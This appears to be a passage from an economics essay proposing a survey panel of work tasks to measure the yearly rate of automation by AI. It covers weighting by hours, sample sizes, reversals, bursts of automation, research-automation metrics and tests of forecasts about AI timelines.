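Suppose a clerk spends 30 hours a week checking invoices and one hour on each of ten other tasks. Software that takes over the invoices automates 9 percent of the clerk's tasks but 75 percent of the clerk's hours. Jones and Tonetti's model weights all tasks equally in defining x. An advantage of weighting by hours is that splitting a task in two on paper doesn't change the result.

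The panel should publish both rates, because comparing them would test Jones and Tonetti's assumption that newly automated tasks use at least an average amount of labour. If the assumption holds, the rate weighted by labour costs should be at least as high as the equally weighted rate.

In their equations, automation's contribution to labour-augmenting productivity equals newly automated tasks' share of labour costs divided by 1 − σ. They use x as a lower limit for that share because nobody has recorded it. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average task, automation would have added 1.2 percentage points a year in private business instead of 2.4. Panel data on hours and wages would let researchers measure the share instead of assuming it. Work on the hours has begun, for example in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026).

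#### What counts as automated

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) distinguish steps that people do by hand, steps they do with AI under human oversight, and steps that AI does by itself. This is a better starting point than a yes-or-no question, which would repeat the dispute about whether a tractor with a driver counts as automation. But the middle group is very broad. It includes a lawyer who asks AI for a synonym and one who glances at a contract that AI has written before sending it.

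Data on human time per unit of work, at a given quality, would be more informative. If checking an invoice used to take six minutes and now takes 30 seconds, human time has fallen by 92 percent. Researchers could then calculate x under several definitions of automation, such as a fall of half, a fall of 90 percent, or no human time at all. They would have to count time spent instructing the machine and correcting its mistakes, or else work that had only shifted to those tasks would look automated.

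The panel should also record the cost per unit of work for both the machine and the worker. For tasks that people still do, researchers could estimate the machine's cost by testing current AI systems every year on a sample of the panel's tasks. They would then know both when AI became able to do a task and when it was first used for that task, which no existing dataset provides.

#### Reversals and timing

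Jones and Tonetti assume that no task ever returns from machines to people. This is plausible over a decade or more but doubtful from one year to the next. A firm may try an AI agent for three months and give up, or restrict it after a security incident, as OpenAI did in July 2026. If machines take over 3 percent of human tasks in a year and tasks equal to 1 percent go back, the net rate is 2 percent. A survey that stops following tasks once they are automated would report 3 percent.

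One survey a year would be enough for most work. A smaller quarterly survey would be worthwhile for office work and programming, because their tools change quickly. The panel could replace a fifth of its tasks each year to bring in new ones, while keeping a separate core that never changes. The core would measure x on a fixed list of tasks, and the full panel would show how new tasks change x.

### How many tasks the panel needs

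Researchers would have to watch about 6,600 unautomated tasks for a year to tell an automation rate of 2.0 percent from one of 2.5 percent. They would expect machines to take over 132 of these tasks at the lower rate and 165 at the higher. At the lower rate, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so a test at the usual 5 percent significance level would reject 2.0 percent as too low only if machines took over more than 154 tasks. If the true rate were 2.5 percent, this would happen 80 percent of the time, the usual standard for a test's power.

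The other rows of the table use the same standards.

| Comparison | Unautomated tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 or 2.5 percent, after one year | 6,600 |
| 2.0 or 2.5 percent, after five years at a constant rate | 1,400 |
| 2 or 5 percent, after one year | 230 |
| One sector at 2.0 percent and another at 2.5, after one year | 13,800 in each |
| One sector at 2 percent and another at 5, after one year | 590 in each |

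Data on about 12,000 tasks, spread evenly over 20 sectors, could reveal large differences between any two sectors within a year. Detecting small differences would take several years.

These numbers are too optimistic because they are correct only if tasks become automated independently of one another. A hospital that buys one new system may automate ten tasks at once. With 20 tasks from each workplace and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample rises from 6,600 tasks to almost 13,000. Sampling fewer tasks from each of many workplaces would be better. Tasks at different workplaces may still depend on the same AI model, and no sampling method removes that connection.

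Mistakes in classifying tasks could distort the estimate more than chance. If interviewers wrongly recorded 1 percent of human tasks as newly automated, a true rate of 2.0 percent would appear to be 3.0 percent. Only about 200 of the 6,600 tasks would then appear to have changed, so a second interviewer could check them all. A small random check of the remaining tasks would catch automation that the first interviewers missed.

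### Constant, rising or in bursts

If x is constant, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, apart from random variation. A panel of 6,600 tasks could show even moderate departures from this. Growth statistics can't show whether x moves between 1.3 and 2 percent, but in the panel these rates would mean 86 newly automated tasks in one year and 132 in another, a difference of about three standard errors if tasks are independent.

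A slow, steady rise in the automation rate is much harder to detect. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, the rate reaches only about 1.2 percent after 20 years, compared with a constant 1 percent in the other economy. Even with 6,600 tasks, refreshed each year, researchers would need roughly 20 years to tell the two economies apart. The panel is therefore well suited to detecting whether AI has changed the speed of automation, but not to finding out soon whether automation will ever finish.

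The automation rate could also fall. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that help machines take over further tasks. Even if automation is eventually complete, the human share of tasks shrinks as a power law, because additional data help less and less. Over a long period, automation rises suddenly and then slows, and the slowdown is apparent by the time machines do about 95 percent of tasks. Under one simple power law, the human share halves in 25 years, then takes 50 years to halve again and 100 years to halve a third time, whereas with a constant automation rate every halving takes 25 years.

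To support this model, the panel would have to show x falling within industries and among similar tasks. A falling rate for the whole economy isn't enough, because the rate also falls when the faster industries run out of tasks.

For bursts of automation, the most useful information is the cost of a machine relative to a worker. Suppose people do 1,000 tasks, this relative cost falls by 25 percent a year for every task, and firms switch to the machine as soon as it is cheaper.

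| Machine's cost today, relative to a worker's | Tasks | Year in which firms switch | Automation rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.33 times | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.33 to 1.78 times | 20 | 2 | 2% |
| 1.78 to 2.37 times | 150 | 3 | 16% |

The cost data would show from the start that the burst was coming. Anyone who looked only at completed automation would see two years at a constant 2 percent and extrapolate that rate. In practice, firms take time to adopt new systems, so the burst would spread over several years.

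### Proposals for measuring research

The automation of research should be measured separately because it could speed up everything else. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes measuring three quantities for each field of research: the share of tasks AI can do, its cost advantage on those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, another way of expressing σ.

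His calculations show why the share of tasks that AI does matters. He starts with a field where machines do half of the research tasks and receive a third of the spending, with σ at 0.5. Making these machines infinitely productive would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers still do, however productive it was. If it took over 80 percent of them, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive for the same speedup.

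Benjamin Jones measures AI's cost advantage by comparing how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from people. If AI is ten times as cost-effective as people on half of its tasks and equally cost-effective on the rest, the ordinary average is 5.5, but his index gives 2.3 at σ = 0.5 because the tasks where AI has no advantage limit the result. Most AI tests report ordinary averages, which would exaggerate AI's value in research where one mistake can ruin the outcome.

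PaperBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, comes close to what he wants. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks and reports how long people and AI took. The best AI at the time could do 21 percent of the tasks. Repeating the test on successive systems would give an automation rate for reproducing research, but it would leave out choosing what to study.

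Bottlenecks are the easiest of the three to study by experiment. Suppose a project has two equally important steps, and AI multiplies the output of one by eight but leaves the other unchanged. Total output then rises by 34 percent if σ is 0.3, 78 percent if it is 0.5 and 126 percent if it is 0.7. These outcomes differ enough that a fairly small experiment could distinguish them. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found a typical value equivalent to a σ of 0.5. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

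An elasticity for research can't simply replace the one for the whole economy. For the whole economy, the panel would help by showing how many new tasks computers take on. Economists could then separate the effect of those new tasks on computers' share of income from the effect of falling computer prices.

#### A yearly count

In METR's note on his timelines model, Kwa suggests several ways to estimate how improvements in AI turn into automation. Researchers could repeat randomised trials of AI's effect on productivity, test older models on the tasks people now give to newer ones, or count the things that become automated each year. They could also estimate the current level of automation from records of coding agents at work, using one AI judge to rate success and another to rate difficulty.

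A yearly count would be especially valuable because his dates depend heavily on this relationship. In the simplified version of his model, AI does 60 percent of AI research tasks at the start of 2027 and 99 percent by September 2031. If it starts 2027 at 50 percent instead, it reaches 99 percent in the middle of 2036. About 200 independent tasks would be enough to tell 50 from 60 percent, so a modest survey could move the forecast by almost five years.

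Testing older models is cheaper and avoids the problem of programmers who refuse to work without AI. But it probably overstates progress, because people give newer models tasks that suit those models, and nobody records the tasks that the old model could do and the new one can't.

#### Records that companies already have

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies. They think it would be relatively easy to collect data on the number of researchers, how computing power is divided between activities, and the capital share of research spending. Software could also record how researchers divide their time, although this raises privacy concerns. Because much of the information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report some of it confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry totals.

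None of these measures is reliable alone. A company that doubles its training cluster raises its capital share even if it automates nothing. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable while they are the bottleneck, so the number of researchers may stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete. Lists of what AI may do without human approval are a promising addition. They would immediately show a new restriction like OpenAI's, though not how much work AI does.

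#### The wider call for research

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, identifies nine "Grand Challenges". Economic growth, innovation and transition dynamics are the most closely related to timing, and the others range from income distribution to safety risks. At a conference in September 2025, the three asked economists to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what it would mean for their fields. Starting from that assumption is a sensible way to prepare for the effects of transformative AI, but it can't show when they will arrive.

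Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a conference chapter in which Diane Coyle and Poquiz warn of an "AI measurement gap", because GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If a free AI tutor replaced paid lessons, measured output could fall while pupils learned more. Coyle and Poquiz propose broader measures of welfare and data collected in real time. Without these, economists could record automation accurately and still misjudge its effect on growth.

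### Would the old rate still apply?

The most serious objection to measuring x is that general-purpose AI may make any earlier rate irrelevant. If that break has already happened, as Bayesian Investor argues, even a more accurate figure for 1950 to 2023 would no longer apply.

A possible break in the rate of automation is a good reason not to extrapolate the old rate, however well economists measure it. It is also a reason to start a panel soon, because researchers need a baseline to detect a break. With 230 independent tasks, they would have an 80 percent chance of noticing within a year that the rate had risen from 2 to 5 percent. But the faster automation would already have begun by then, so the panel should also track earlier signs of a change.

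The most useful data may be the cost of teaching a machine a new task. Suppose a task costs an industry $200,000 a year in wages, and a machine built for it would cost $1 million to develop. Even if the machine ran for free, it would take five years to pay for itself. If a general-purpose system could learn the task for $10,000 and also ran for free, it would pay for itself in less than three weeks. If training costs fell this much across unrelated tasks, the main reason to expect a long tail of slow automation would disappear. Bayesian Investor accepts that training a robot for many particular tasks may still be expensive, so this cost is also a fair test of the blog's forecast.

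The tests on the panel's own tasks would provide two other signs. One is the same AI system starting to succeed at many unrelated tasks within a few months. The other is a shorter delay between the capability date and the use date. If both appeared while x was still 2 percent, a forecast based on that figure would be hard to defend.

Researchers should report digital and physical work separately, since a sudden change in the automation rate may affect only one of them. If 30 percent of human tasks are digital and their automation rate jumps to 10 percent, while the rate for everything else stays at 2 percent, the overall rate rises to 4.4 percent. Researchers could easily mistake that first-year figure for the start of a general acceleration. After ten years, the overall rate falls to 3.2 percent because most of the digital tasks have been automated.

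The panel could also track specific tasks. Bayesian Investor forecasts that AI will overtake people by about 2030, but only at the tasks that economic growth requires. If the forecast fails on a task, it could easily be defended afterwards by claiming that growth didn't require that task, so Bayesian Investor, Jones and Tonetti should agree in advance on which tasks count. Electrical work, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing, would be a good choice because an economy that is rapidly building factories and data centres needs a lot of it. If electricians' hours per building have hardly changed by 2030, the forecast will have failed on a task that growth clearly requires.
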